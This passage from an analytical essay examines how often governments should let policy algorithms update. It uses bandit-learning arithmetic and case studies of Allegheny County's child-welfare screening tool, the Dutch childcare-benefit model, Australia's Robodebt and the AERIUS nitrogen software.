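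If a fault cost €100,000 a day, even the best schedule of later reviews would cost about €2,800 a day, so the city should approve updates in advance. The choice depends on whether undetected faults or outdated settings do more damage per day. The calculation assumes that every review finds every fault and that the harm stops once the fault is found. It therefore understates the case for prior approval when the harm is permanent, such as a family losing its home.

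Average losses may also not show who bears them. A loss of €100 a day might be one cent for each of 10,000 residents, or €100 for one person who cannot afford it. A legislature might reasonably insist on prior approval in the second case, even though the totals are the same.

People also benefit from stable rules because they can plan around them. If each change of parking price costs residents €60,000 in disrupted plans, the city should add that to the €20,000 cost of the review, which doubles the best interval to 40 days.

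Finally, the ideal setting may stay almost constant for months and then jump, as infection rates do in an outbreak. A fixed 20-day schedule would waste reviews in the quiet months and could still miss the start of an outbreak. A better rule would also require an update whenever the latest results differed sharply from the forecast.

### When a few updates are enough

Some optimizers work in a stable world and update only because they are still learning. Suppose a tax office has 1,000,000 reminder letters to send and must learn which of two wordings persuades more people to pay. Researchers measure the cost of learning as *regret*, which here is the money the office loses by not using the better wording in every letter.

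The office could send a first batch of $n$ letters, half with each wording, and then use the more successful wording for the rest. The test itself costs at most about $n$ payments. It measures the difference between the wordings with an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a mistaken choice costs up to about $N/\sqrt{n}$ payments, where $N$ is the total number of letters. The two costs are equal when

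$$n = \frac{N}{\sqrt{n}}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = N^{2/3} = 10{,}000$$

With three batches, the office could stop to look at the results after about 2,700 letters and again after about 140,000. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, analyse this kind of plan for any number of batches, $M$. Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, worst-case regret increases as

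$$N^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

For a million decisions, the formula gives these orders of magnitude:

| Number of batches | Approximate worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| Unlimited | 1,000 |

If the office sends every letter in one batch, it learns nothing until all of them are out. Splitting the letters into two batches brings by far the largest gain, and using more than five adds little. Officials could therefore examine every new version of a stable policy without losing much of the benefit of learning.

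The result does not hold if the best choice keeps changing. Bastani and colleagues rejected this kind of plan for Eva because early test results would soon have stopped describing current travellers. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, study algorithms for such changing conditions. One remedy is to discard old results at regular intervals and start learning again.

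Suppose the algorithm starts again every $\Delta$ decisions. Within each interval, learning costs about $\sqrt{\Delta}$, so over $N$ decisions it costs about $N/\sqrt{\Delta}$. If $V$ is the total amount by which the options' average payoffs change, relying on outdated results costs about $\Delta V$. Balancing these costs gives

$$\Delta \approx \left(\frac{N}{V}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{regret} \approx V^{1/3}N^{2/3}$$

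For a million decisions and a $V$ of 8, the algorithm should restart every 2,500 decisions, or 400 times. Even then, its worst-case regret is about 20,000, compared with 1,250 for five batches in a stable world. A legislature that wants to limit updates should therefore first ask how quickly the best choice changes. It could approve each new wording of the tax letter, but not each night's border testing plan during an epidemic.

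### Why some financial markets slow trading down

Stock exchanges usually process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news changes a share's value, traders race to buy or sell at the old price before others can withdraw their offers. Being a fraction of a second faster can be very profitable, so firms spend heavily on speed.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose *frequent batch auctions* to end this race. An exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Traders would have to compete on price, because arriving earlier within the period would bring no advantage. The US exchange IEX instead uses a *speed bump*, which delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds so that the exchange has time to adjust the prices of certain waiting orders before a faster trader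 can exploit them.

Society loses little from these delays, because much of what the fastest trader gains comes from slower traders. In the update model, speed may be worth a great deal to one firm while $v$ for society as a whole is close to zero. Finding an infected traveller sooner through Eva, however, did not come at another country's expense, so the case for slowing down trading does not automatically apply to public policy.

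The argument for collecting requests before allocating applies where residents compete to be first. If a city released scarce clinic appointments whenever its optimizer found a gap, people with fast internet connections or automated booking programs could take most of them. The city could instead collect requests for a day and then allocate the appointments by need or lottery.

Market delays of 350 microseconds, or even a tenth of a second, are also far too short for anyone to inspect an algorithm.

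### Designing a rate limit

A *rate limit* caps how often or how far a policy may change. The simplest kind limits frequency, for example by allowing a new parking price only on the first Monday of the month. Residents can then plan ahead, and a reviewer has fewer versions to examine. But a month's worth of change may arrive at once, and the limit adds little oversight unless someone uses the extra time to check the next version.

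A cap on the size of each change prevents sudden jumps. If the parking price could move by only 50 cents a week, drivers would have time to adjust, and officials could notice a faulty sensor before the price reached the ceiling. Small changes can still add up, as they may in Allegheny County's child-welfare screening, so the council would also need a cap on the total change since its last approval. The council might let the price move by up to €1 in either direction before the optimizer had to wait for a vote.

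Such caps work badly when conditions change abruptly. In mid-August, Greece grey-listed several countries on the same day, and Eva temporarily shifted many more tests to exploring the new situation. A strict cap on changes in test allocation would have slowed that response when officials knew least about the travellers still arriving.

The legislature could instead delay each change. Greece announced changes to its country lists a week in advance, which gave travellers time to get a test or cancel. A similar delay for a new model would let an auditor run it alongside the old one and compare their decisions before it took effect. The delay is useful only if somebody has the power to stop the change, and it harms people who urgently need the new version.

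Emergency exceptions can reduce that harm, but the law has to say which changes count as emergencies. For ducks, tightening hunting limits is clearly the cautious choice, and the Fish and Wildlife Service may do it faster than it can loosen them. The cautious choice is less clear at a border, where a new restriction may protect residents from infection while costing hotel workers their jobs. Restrictions can also stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. Greece grey-listed ten countries that summer and removed only the Netherlands from the list while Eva was running. A law could let officials impose such a restriction immediately, but the restriction would expire after two weeks unless they published new evidence for keeping it.

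## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, and drift through updates

A law can keep its wording for decades while its effects change. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, the political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004) used the word *drift* for cases where circumstances change, nobody adapts the policy, and it stops doing what it used to do. A minimum wage fixed in dollars drifts as prices rise. Hacker wrote about American social programmes, which mostly kept their formal structure but protected people less as jobs and families became less secure. Drift can be deliberate, because opponents who lack the votes to repeal a programme may still block the amendments it needs.

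Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen (2005), in *Beyond Continuity*, describe drift alongside other kinds of gradual change. In *layering*, reformers add new rules to an existing institution without replacing it, and the additions slowly change how it works. In *conversion*, people use an existing institution for a new purpose.

Strictly, Hacker's term "drift" applies to a model that nobody updates while the world changes around it. When engineers update the model, the change is closer to layering if they add a data source and to conversion if they change what the model predicts. But the legislators who authorized the policy may not have decided on the updates or even noticed them. For them, a run of updates has the same result as drift, because the policy changes while the wording of the statute stays the same.

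### The Allegheny tool, version by version

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires an investigation of every abuse allegation but lets the county decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the staff who make that choice have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records about the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The staff make more than 80 decisions a day, according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Before the tool existed, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones.

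The tool predicts an outcome and leaves the decision to a person, so it is not strictly a policy optimizer. At the highest and lowest scores, though, the software fills in a default decision, which a supervisor can override. Investigators never see the score.

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes how the developers and the county replaced the first version of the tool in late 2018. The dates of the later changes come from *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023). Two of these three researchers had helped to build the tool.

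| | August 2016 (version 1) | Late 2018 (version 2) | From October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Removal from home within two years, or a new report within two years of a dismissed one | Removal only | Removal only |
| Records used | Child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health, public benefits | Benefits and most behavioural health fields dropped; birth records and the allegation itself added | Revised in January 2019, after a change in the available data |
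| Statistical method | Logistic regression | LASSO | LASSO |
| Score shown | Highest for any child, on either outcome | Highest for any child | Highest for any child |
| Default: investigate | 18 or more | 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or under | Unchanged |
| Default: dismiss | None | 10 or less, all children 12 or older | 12 or less, all children 7 or older |

The late-2018 update changed every layer of the policy at once. The developers stopped predicting new reports because a custody dispute can produce many calls about the same issue and Black children are most over-represented at the reporting stage. Screeners had also found that model's high scores unconvincing.

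The switch from logistic regression to LASSO had a firmer technical basis. Logistic regression is a standard formula for turning weighted factors into a probability, and LASSO is the method Greece used to define its traveller types. The developers tested each method on pairs of cases in which one child was later removed and the other was not. LASSO ranked the pair correctly 76 percent of the time and logistic regression 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two methods more complex than LASSO did about as well, but engineers would have found them harder to debug.

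Public-benefits data was dropped from the model because the format of the records had changed since the developers built version 1, and the new records no longer matched the old. This mismatch incidentally settled the political question of whether a family's history of food assistance should count towards an investigation.

One example in the developers' report shows how such changes can affect a family. The older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, and the younger scored 7 and 11, so the screener saw the highest score, 15. If the removal scores had stayed the same in later versions, the screener would have seen a 12 from late 2018. From October 2019, the software would have recommended dismissing the report if both children were at least 7 years old. The family would have been treated differently without having changed, though the later treatment may well be better.

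Showing only the highest score in a household also gives larger families a higher risk of an investigation. Each score covers 5 percent of the child records in the developers' data, so scores of 18 to 20 should cover the top 15 percent of children. Yet 24 percent of reports met the test for a default investigation. In a household of three children with unrelated scores, the chance that at least one scores 18 or more is $1 - 0.85^3$, or 39 percent. The real effect is smaller because siblings share a family history.

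### Who decided, and who heard about it

The Pennsylvania legislature left the handling of neglect reports to the counties, and Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) made the decisions within the limits of state law. It chose the developers through a competition that began in 2014, with support from a private foundation. DHS says its leadership made later changes to the screening rules, with input from frontline staff and its own data analysis. The developers' report on version 2 explains the changes in detail but mentions no vote by the elected county council.

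Voters who disliked the tool could at least have held the county's elected chief executive responsible for it. When the political scientist Virginia Eubanks criticized the tool, his office released the department's reply (Eubanks 2018).

The public got explanations of each version months after it came into use. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the developers' report on version 1 appeared in April 2017, eight months after the launch, and the report on version 2 appeared in April 2019, about five months after the switch. The department had also held community meetings, including six specifically about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) lists the stakeholders named in the county's process evaluation as department staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The list does not include parents under investigation.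 According to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), one provider wanted to know what would keep the tool transparent whoever was in charge of it.

The department had also commissioned two ethicists, who approved of the tool. Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) shows that they had reviewed its planned design, so their approval came before the new outcome, data and method.

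These changes came months or years apart, and a county council could easily have kept up, so speed cannot explain why the decisions stayed inside the department. Saward's doubts about the acceleration theory fit this case better than Rosa's account. The technical form of the changes may still have helped keep them off the council's agenda.

Records of the tool's history are also inconsistent. Rittenhouse and her co-authors date version 3 from July 2019. In July 2021, the county gave researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) the weights then in use, which the researchers classed as a revision of version 2, distinct from a later version 3. The two groups may have numbered the versions differently. The developers' report gives the original threshold for dismissal as a score below 11, but Rittenhouse and her co-authors give it as below 11 in one place and below 10 in another. The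 rule for default investigations covers 16-year-olds, but the label on the screener's display reads "Under Age 16".

### Design choices as policy choices

Marissa Gerchick and colleagues (2023) argue in the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* that the tool's developers were making policy when they designed it. They point to a footnote in which the developers called one threshold for selecting variables "rather arbitrary". Such a choice could determine whether a parent's diagnosis raised a family's chance of being investigated.

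The county gave the researchers nearly the same data on reports from 2010 to 2014 that the developers had used for version 2. It also gave them three months of scores from early 2021 and the weights of several versions. The researchers retrained the model without certain kinds of data, then checked how much accuracy it lost and whose scores changed.

The researchers tested the model without juvenile probation records, which were linked to 27 percent of reports about Black households and 9 percent of the others. The model's ranking accuracy fell from 73.9 to 73.7 percent, and the share of affected families labelled high-risk fell by more than 10 percent. Accuracy fell by the same small amount when the researchers removed every variable recording whether someone had *ever* been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain benefits, a history that a parent can never clear. In some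 cases, a record of behavioural health treatment for the alleged perpetrator added up to three points to a child's score.

They also examined the rule of showing one result per household. When each child had a separate score, Black and non-Black families received most scores at similar rates. Under the household rule, 33 percent of Black households were classified as high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. In one hypothetical family, the child named as the victim scores 5, but a 15-year-old sibling scores 18, so the household is classified as high-risk.

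The researchers asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. A county spokesman later declined to answer questions about the critique, Youth Today reported. The department's director, Erin Dalton, has defended the tool in general terms, arguing in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that nobody should have to make as many as 16,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". In its 2024 review of the research, the department responded to the charge of racial bias by citing studies that found smaller racial gaps after the county adopted the tool.

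Those studies do not refute the ACLU's argument, because the department compares the tool with screeners working alone, while the ACLU compares it with other versions that would have been about as accurate. The tool could have narrowed the racial gap and still left it wider than another design would have. A council could choose between designs of nearly equal accuracy if someone showed it the options.

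### What the evaluations could measure

Rittenhouse and her co-authors compared neglect reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 5.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than other reports with the same risk score. The tool reduced that gap by 2.7 points, or 46 percent. Much of the change seems to have come from investigating more high-risk white children. The researchers make no claim about whether families were better off.

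The county also commissioned an outside evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). They compared the 17 months from late October 2019 with a period before August 2016, leaving out the three years in which the county changed the tool most. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), they found more investigations of high-risk children and fewer of low-risk ones. The racial gap in later removals disappeared, though that result was not statistically significant. The evaluators said the timing of the updates and the pandemic made their work much harder. Their results reflect the combined effect of the tool and the policies around it, and cannot show what any single update did.

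Screeners reduce the effect of updates because they don't always follow the score. Under version 1, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the default investigations. In the first year, a software fault showed screeners some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that screeners' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Using transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, Wildeman (2026) reports in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If Allegheny's screeners behave similarly, an update that moves a family from 9 to 11 may change little, while one that moves it from 17 to 18 changes both the default and the attention the score gets.

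The tool was still in use in October 2026, according to Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The page describes the predicted outcome as a child "experiencing harm within two years". The technical reports define it as a court-ordered removal, which depends on what caseworkers and judges do as well as on what happens to the child. Readers of the page cannot tell whether the county has changed the model or only simplified the description.

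The US Justice Department has also looked into whether the tool treats parents with disabilities unfairly. HRDAG (2023), a human rights research group, shares that concern. According to *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a newsletter strongly critical of such tools, the inquiry began in 2022 and had produced no public findings by July 2026.

### The arithmetic of small updates

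Allegheny made a few large changes. Suppose instead that an agency updates its software every two weeks, and each of the 26 updates in a year flips 2 percent of its yes-or-no decisions, chosen independently of earlier flips. If $p$ is the share that each update flips, the share of decisions that differ from the starting version after $n$ updates is

$$d_n = \frac{1-(1-2p)^n}{2}$$

A decision differs only if it has flipped an odd number of times, since a second flip restores the original answer. That is why the total is less than 26 times 2 percent. With $p = 0.02$ and $n = 26$,

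$$d_{26} = \frac{1-0.96^{26}}{2} \approx 0.33$$

In an office that makes 80 decisions a day, the first update changes one or two of them. By the end of the year, 26 decisions a day, about a third, differ from what the original version would have decided.

The share of decisions that differ depends heavily on the independence assumption. It would never exceed 2 percent if every update flipped the same borderline cases back and forth, but it would reach 52 percent if each update flipped cases that no earlier one had touched. The changed decisions are not necessarily worse, since the updates may be correcting errors.

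An agency that alerted its council only when a single update changed 5 percent of decisions would never send an alert. If it instead compared each new version with the last one the council had approved, it would send an alert at the third update, after six weeks. Regulators of AI products face a similar choice when they decide which updates need new approval.

The comparison is easy to make. Rittenhouse and her co-authors had version 3 scores for reports going back to January 2013, long before that version existed. Before switching, a department could run its old and new versions on the same past reports and publish how many defaults would change, and for which families.

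### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

That check requires distinct versions to compare. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare-benefit claims for closer review. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, described the model as self-learning, meaning it adjusted itself as it processed more cases. The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the claims it selected but received no explanation of the scores. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made many repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors.

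A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in November 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, appeared in December, and the government resigned the following month. The committee could trace from documents and testimony how political pressure to stop fraud, rigid enforcement by the authority and strict court rulings had combined against parents. It also criticized ministers for giving Parliament poor information. A broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reported in 2024.

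Testimony is much less useful for reconstructing the model. Officials who never learned why a family had a high score could not explain it to a committee years later, and no witness can recall the weights a self-learning model had in a particular month. To establish why the model selected one family and not another, investigators would need the exact version in use on the day it scored them. Allegheny's engineers retrained their tool at intervals and the county kept the weights, so it could give several versions to the ACLU.

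## Australia's Robodebt, a fixed rule that oversight still took years to stop

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler calculation than the Dutch model, and officials hardly changed it while it was in use from 2015 to 2019. The government used it to demand that people repay welfare benefits, often because of income they had not earned while on benefit. The method was unlawful, and the government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

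Robodebt can therefore serve as a control case for the acceleration thesis, the idea that democratic bodies lose control of things that move faster than they do. Overseers had years to examine a single formula, but income averaging still continued until November 2019.

In 2022 a new government appointed Catherine Holmes to lead a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of what went wrong.

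### How averaging turned a correct income into a debt

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the income recipients had reported with the wages employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year.

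Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claims no benefit. In the second half she has no job, receives benefit for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Averaging divides the A$26,000 by all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Her supposed overpayment is

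$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 200) = 5{,}200$$

She must repay A$5,200 of the A$6,500 she received, and the scheme's 10 percent penalty raises the bill to A$5,720. But her reports and her employer's figure were both correct, and she owed nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose income is the same every fortnight. Before Robodebt, staff used it only occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of a steady income. In 2014 the department's own analysis showed that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the inquiry's findings that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released.

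Robodebt also multiplied the number of cases. Staff had been reviewing about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. The new scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Reviewing them at the old pace would have taken 43 years. After its online system fully launched in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

The government changed some details of Robodebt but kept treating average income as proof of what someone had earned. It twice extended the scheme to more financial years. In 2017 the department renamed the system, suspended averaging in some reviews from February to August, and added a manual step before the software could calculate a debt by averaging.

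### Who examined the scheme, and when

| Date | Institution | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services | Warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law |
| March 2015 | Cabinet committee | Approved the scheme from a proposal that did not mention averaging |
| January–April 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Investigated, and found that the system's rules matched the law |
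| From 2017 | Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Set aside individual debts that rested on averaging |
| After April 2017 | Senate committee | Criticized the scheme, without stopping it |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors | Advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible |
| May 2019 | Voters | Re-elected the government |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt |
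| 19 November 2019 | Minister for Government Services | Announced an end to debts based solely on averaging |
| 27 November 2019 | Federal Court | Made orders, agreed by both sides, that Deanna Amato's debt was invalid |
| June 2021 | Federal Court | Approved a first settlement of A$112 million |
| August 2022–July 2023 | Royal Commission | Investigated and reported |
| June 2026 | Federal Court | Approved a second settlement, agreed in September 2025, with A$475 million in compensation |

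The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, took only about three months. The media were already running many stories about wrong debts by January 2017, four months after the full launch. By then, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organizations, had written to the minister to explain how averaging produced these debts.

The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but averaging continued for another 34 months. Some people whom the department pursued for debts died by suicide.

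### The legal advice that officials kept back

In February 2015, Human Services told the minister that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the department's draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. Officials had left averaging out of the draft and falsely written that the method of assessing income would not change.

Parliament never voted on averaging. The Royal Commission thought a bill to rewrite the basis of past benefits would certainly have met opposition. But Parliament did make old debts easier to pursue in 2016 by abolishing a six-year limit on recovering them.

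In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that the department's permanent head had officials drop the request because she worried the Ombudsman might discover that the scheme was unlawful.

Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new opinion in which one of its lawyers supported averaging "as a last resort", but it did not hand over the warning from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials provided the warning but falsely claimed that Human Services had since removed the legal problem by letting recipients correct the figures. The plan had always allowed recipients to do this.

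Concealment does not fully excuse the Ombudsman's report. The office had two contradictory opinions and an explanation that the Royal Commission thought made no sense, but it chose not to question the scheme's legal basis. It also accepted a good deal of input from the department it was investigating. Ministers then cited the report against their critics, including the Senate committee. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded the office not to mention it in a follow-up report.

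The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including the permanent head of Human Services and the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet.

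### Tribunal rulings that stayed out of sight

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From 2017, members such as the law professor Terry Carney set aside debts because an average could not show what someone had actually earned. But the tribunal did not publish decisions from its first tier. Human Services corrected the debt in each case and kept averaging other people's income.

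The department could have appealed if it thought the members were wrong. But an appeal would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. The law required the head of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but that department took little interest in them until mid-2018.

Then a tribunal member relied on an article by Carney, who had left the tribunal. The article and the member's use of it prompted Social Services to consult outside solicitors, who advised in a draft opinion that August that averaging was not permissible. The department neither had the opinion finalized nor acted on it. Still, Carney's article had led the department to ask whether averaging was permissible, which his unpublished rulings had not done.

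People who asked for the government's documents also had little success. Justin Warren, a technology expert, requested papers about the scheme's origins under freedom of information law in 2017. According to Grata Fund, which supports public-interest litigation, the tribunal eventually ruled that the government had to release only one of twelve contested documents.

### Twenty thousand notices a week

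Human Services made recipients disprove their debts, which kept many errors from reaching anyone who could correct them. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online. In the 2015 pilots, about 60 percent did not respond.

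Deanna Amato was one of the people who did not receive the letters, because the department used an old address. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, the government calculated a debt of A$2,754 and seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt.

Few of these cases could have reached the tribunal in the scheme's first months. By 27 January 2017, Human Services had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reports 2,699 appeals over welfare debts of all kinds in the year to March 2017, of which 960 succeeded. Even if every appeal had concerned Robodebt, there would have been fewer than three appeals for every 100 people with averaged debts.

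Officials also blamed the volume of tribunal decisions. The manager of an appeals branch told the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 each per year. The staff had other work, but the department needed only a few people to pick out rulings that raised the same legal objection. The commission later recommended a system for doing this.

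### Why the courts and voters came late

The cases that finally changed the government's position reached the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, Human Services recalculated the claimant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case. It also asked the Solicitor-General for an opinion, and the advice it received in September led the government to settle with Amato, a later claimant. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) announced the court's orders on 27 November. According to Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*, the orders described the conclusion that a debt existed as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

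Both cases began and ended within a year. Most of the delay came earlier, while people who had received notices had to realize that the method might be unlawful and find the means to sue. Carney (2019) points out in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?* that legal experts had explained the errors three years before the government conceded.

Elections did not stop the scheme any sooner. The online system had not fully launched when Australians voted in July 2016, and the governing Coalition planned to extend the scheme. Voters returned the Coalition in May 2019, when the complaints were well known, but a general election decides many questions at once. The Labor government elected in May 2022, 30 months after averaging ended, had promised a royal commission, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

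Compensation has taken longer still. The Federal Court approved the first settlement, of A$112 million, on 11 June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. After the Royal Commission's findings, lawyers appealed against that settlement and won an additional A$475 million. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the additional sum, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Those who choose an individual assessment will not be paid until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

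The Royal Commission mostly recommended remedies for secrecy and weak review. It said the tribunal's successor should publish important first-tier rulings, departments should have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, and every Cabinet proposal should state whether it needs legislation. It also wanted agencies to let independent experts examine their algorithms. None of its recommendations would limit how often a rule may change.

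In its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations in the commission's report, at least in principle. It did not accept a separate recommendation at the end of the report to repeal the exemption for Cabinet documents in freedom of information law.

### What the acceleration thesis can still explain

Robodebt supports Saward's view that institutions can lose control of a policy even when it is not changing quickly. Slower updates would not have helped, because the formula did not change. Officials could still hide legal advice, and recipients still had to contest their debts one by one.

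A follower of Rosa could reply that the scheme did involve acceleration, because the department went from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week. A cap on notices would have limited the harm while the legal question remained open. But acceleration explains why the scheme hurt so many people better than it explains the long delay, because a single published ruling on the formula could have exposed the fault in all those notices.

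Scheuerman's supporters could point out that the executive bypassed Parliament. Only 41 days passed between the first formal brief to the minister and the Cabinet committee's approval. But the first debts dated from 2010 to 2013, so no sudden social change required a quick decision. Ministers wanted savings for the next budget, and officials hurried to provide them.

Robodebt also doesn't show that a changing rule would be as easy to correct as a fixed one. Once the government had conceded that averaging alone could not prove a debt, it could identify the debts that relied on averaging and cancel them all. If Human Services had changed the formula every week for four years, it could have argued that Amato's case did not decide whether the other 200 or so versions were lawful. Its staff would also have needed a record of each version to work out who was owed a refund.

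## Court challenges to decisions whose software has since changed

By the time a court rules on a decision, the agency may have replaced the software behind it. Dutch judges face this regularly because every autumn the government releases a new version of AERIUS Calculator, the program used for many building and farming permits.

AERIUS estimates how much nitrogen a project will add to protected nature. Manure, traffic and industry release nitrogen compounds into the air. These settle on bogs and heaths and fertilize the soil, but the plants there need poor soil. AERIUS only makes a prediction, and officials grant or refuse the permit, so it is not a policy optimizer. But a court reviewing an old permit still has to decide which version of the software counts.

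### What AERIUS calculates

A livestock farmer enters the planned number of animals and how they will be housed. AERIUS works out how much ammonia they will emit, and a dispersion model estimates how much nitrogen will come down on each hexagon of a map. In simplified form,

$$D = n \, e \, k$$

Here $n$ is the number of animals, $e$ is the ammonia each one emits in a year, and $k$ is the deposition on a given hexagon for each kilogram emitted. $D$ is in moles of nitrogen per hectare per year, and a mole of nitrogen weighs 14 grams. If 200 cows emit 10 kilograms each and $k$ is 0.0005, the farm deposits 1 mole per hectare per year. If researchers revise the emission factor to 12 kilograms, the next release will show 1.2 moles, even though the farmer has changed nothing.

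RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment, updates AERIUS Calculator every year to keep it accurate and current (RIVM, *Actualisatie AERIUS Calculator 2025*, 2025). According to AERIUS (2024), the 2024 release included a new version of the dispersion model and new data on emissions, existing deposition and the location of vulnerable natural areas.

Such data can determine whether a project needs a permit. Since January 2022, AERIUS has not counted deposition more than 25 kilometres from its source. Part of the province of Groningen lay farther than that from any overloaded habitat, so nobody there needed a nitrogen permit. Provincie Groningen's *Juridische notitie rode hexagonen Marconi Delfzijl* (2024) concerns an area where this was true only until 1 October 2024, when the 2024 release took effect.

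A minister has to amend a regulation to bring each release into force. The official gazette published the amendments for the 2024 release (Staatscourant, 2024) and the 2025 release that replaced it (Staatscourant, 2025). A judge can therefore look up which release applied on any given day. The city's parking optimizer would leave no such public record unless someone required it.

### The duty to open the "black box"

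In 2015 the province of Noord-Brabant granted permits to six livestock farms near two protected peat bogs. One farm, with 300 dairy cows, 70 young cattle and 320 pigs, would add at most 2.99 moles (about 42 grams) of nitrogen per hectare a year. The province relied on a national programme that forecast a fall in nitrogen and let new projects use part of the expected reduction. A local conservation group appealed, complaining that outsiders could hardly find out the assumptions behind the forecasts and the AERIUS calculation software.

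The Council of State (Raad van State), the country's highest general administrative court, largely accepted this complaint in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017). It warned that a partly automated decision can be a "black box" to the people it affects, which puts them at a disadvantage against the government in court. Ministers therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme in full, in good time and without waiting for a request, so that opponents could have an expert check them and a judge could review the result.

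The court then applied this duty. Calculated ammonia emissions had fallen by almost 70 percent since 1990, but the measured concentration in the air had stopped falling in 2000. The province said that the forecast allowed for this, but none of the documents showed how. It also claimed a safety margin because the programme assumed economic growth of 2.5 percent a year. The programme did not state how much growth the government expected, so nobody could work out the size of the margin. The court upheld both objections, and neither depended on reading the software's source code.

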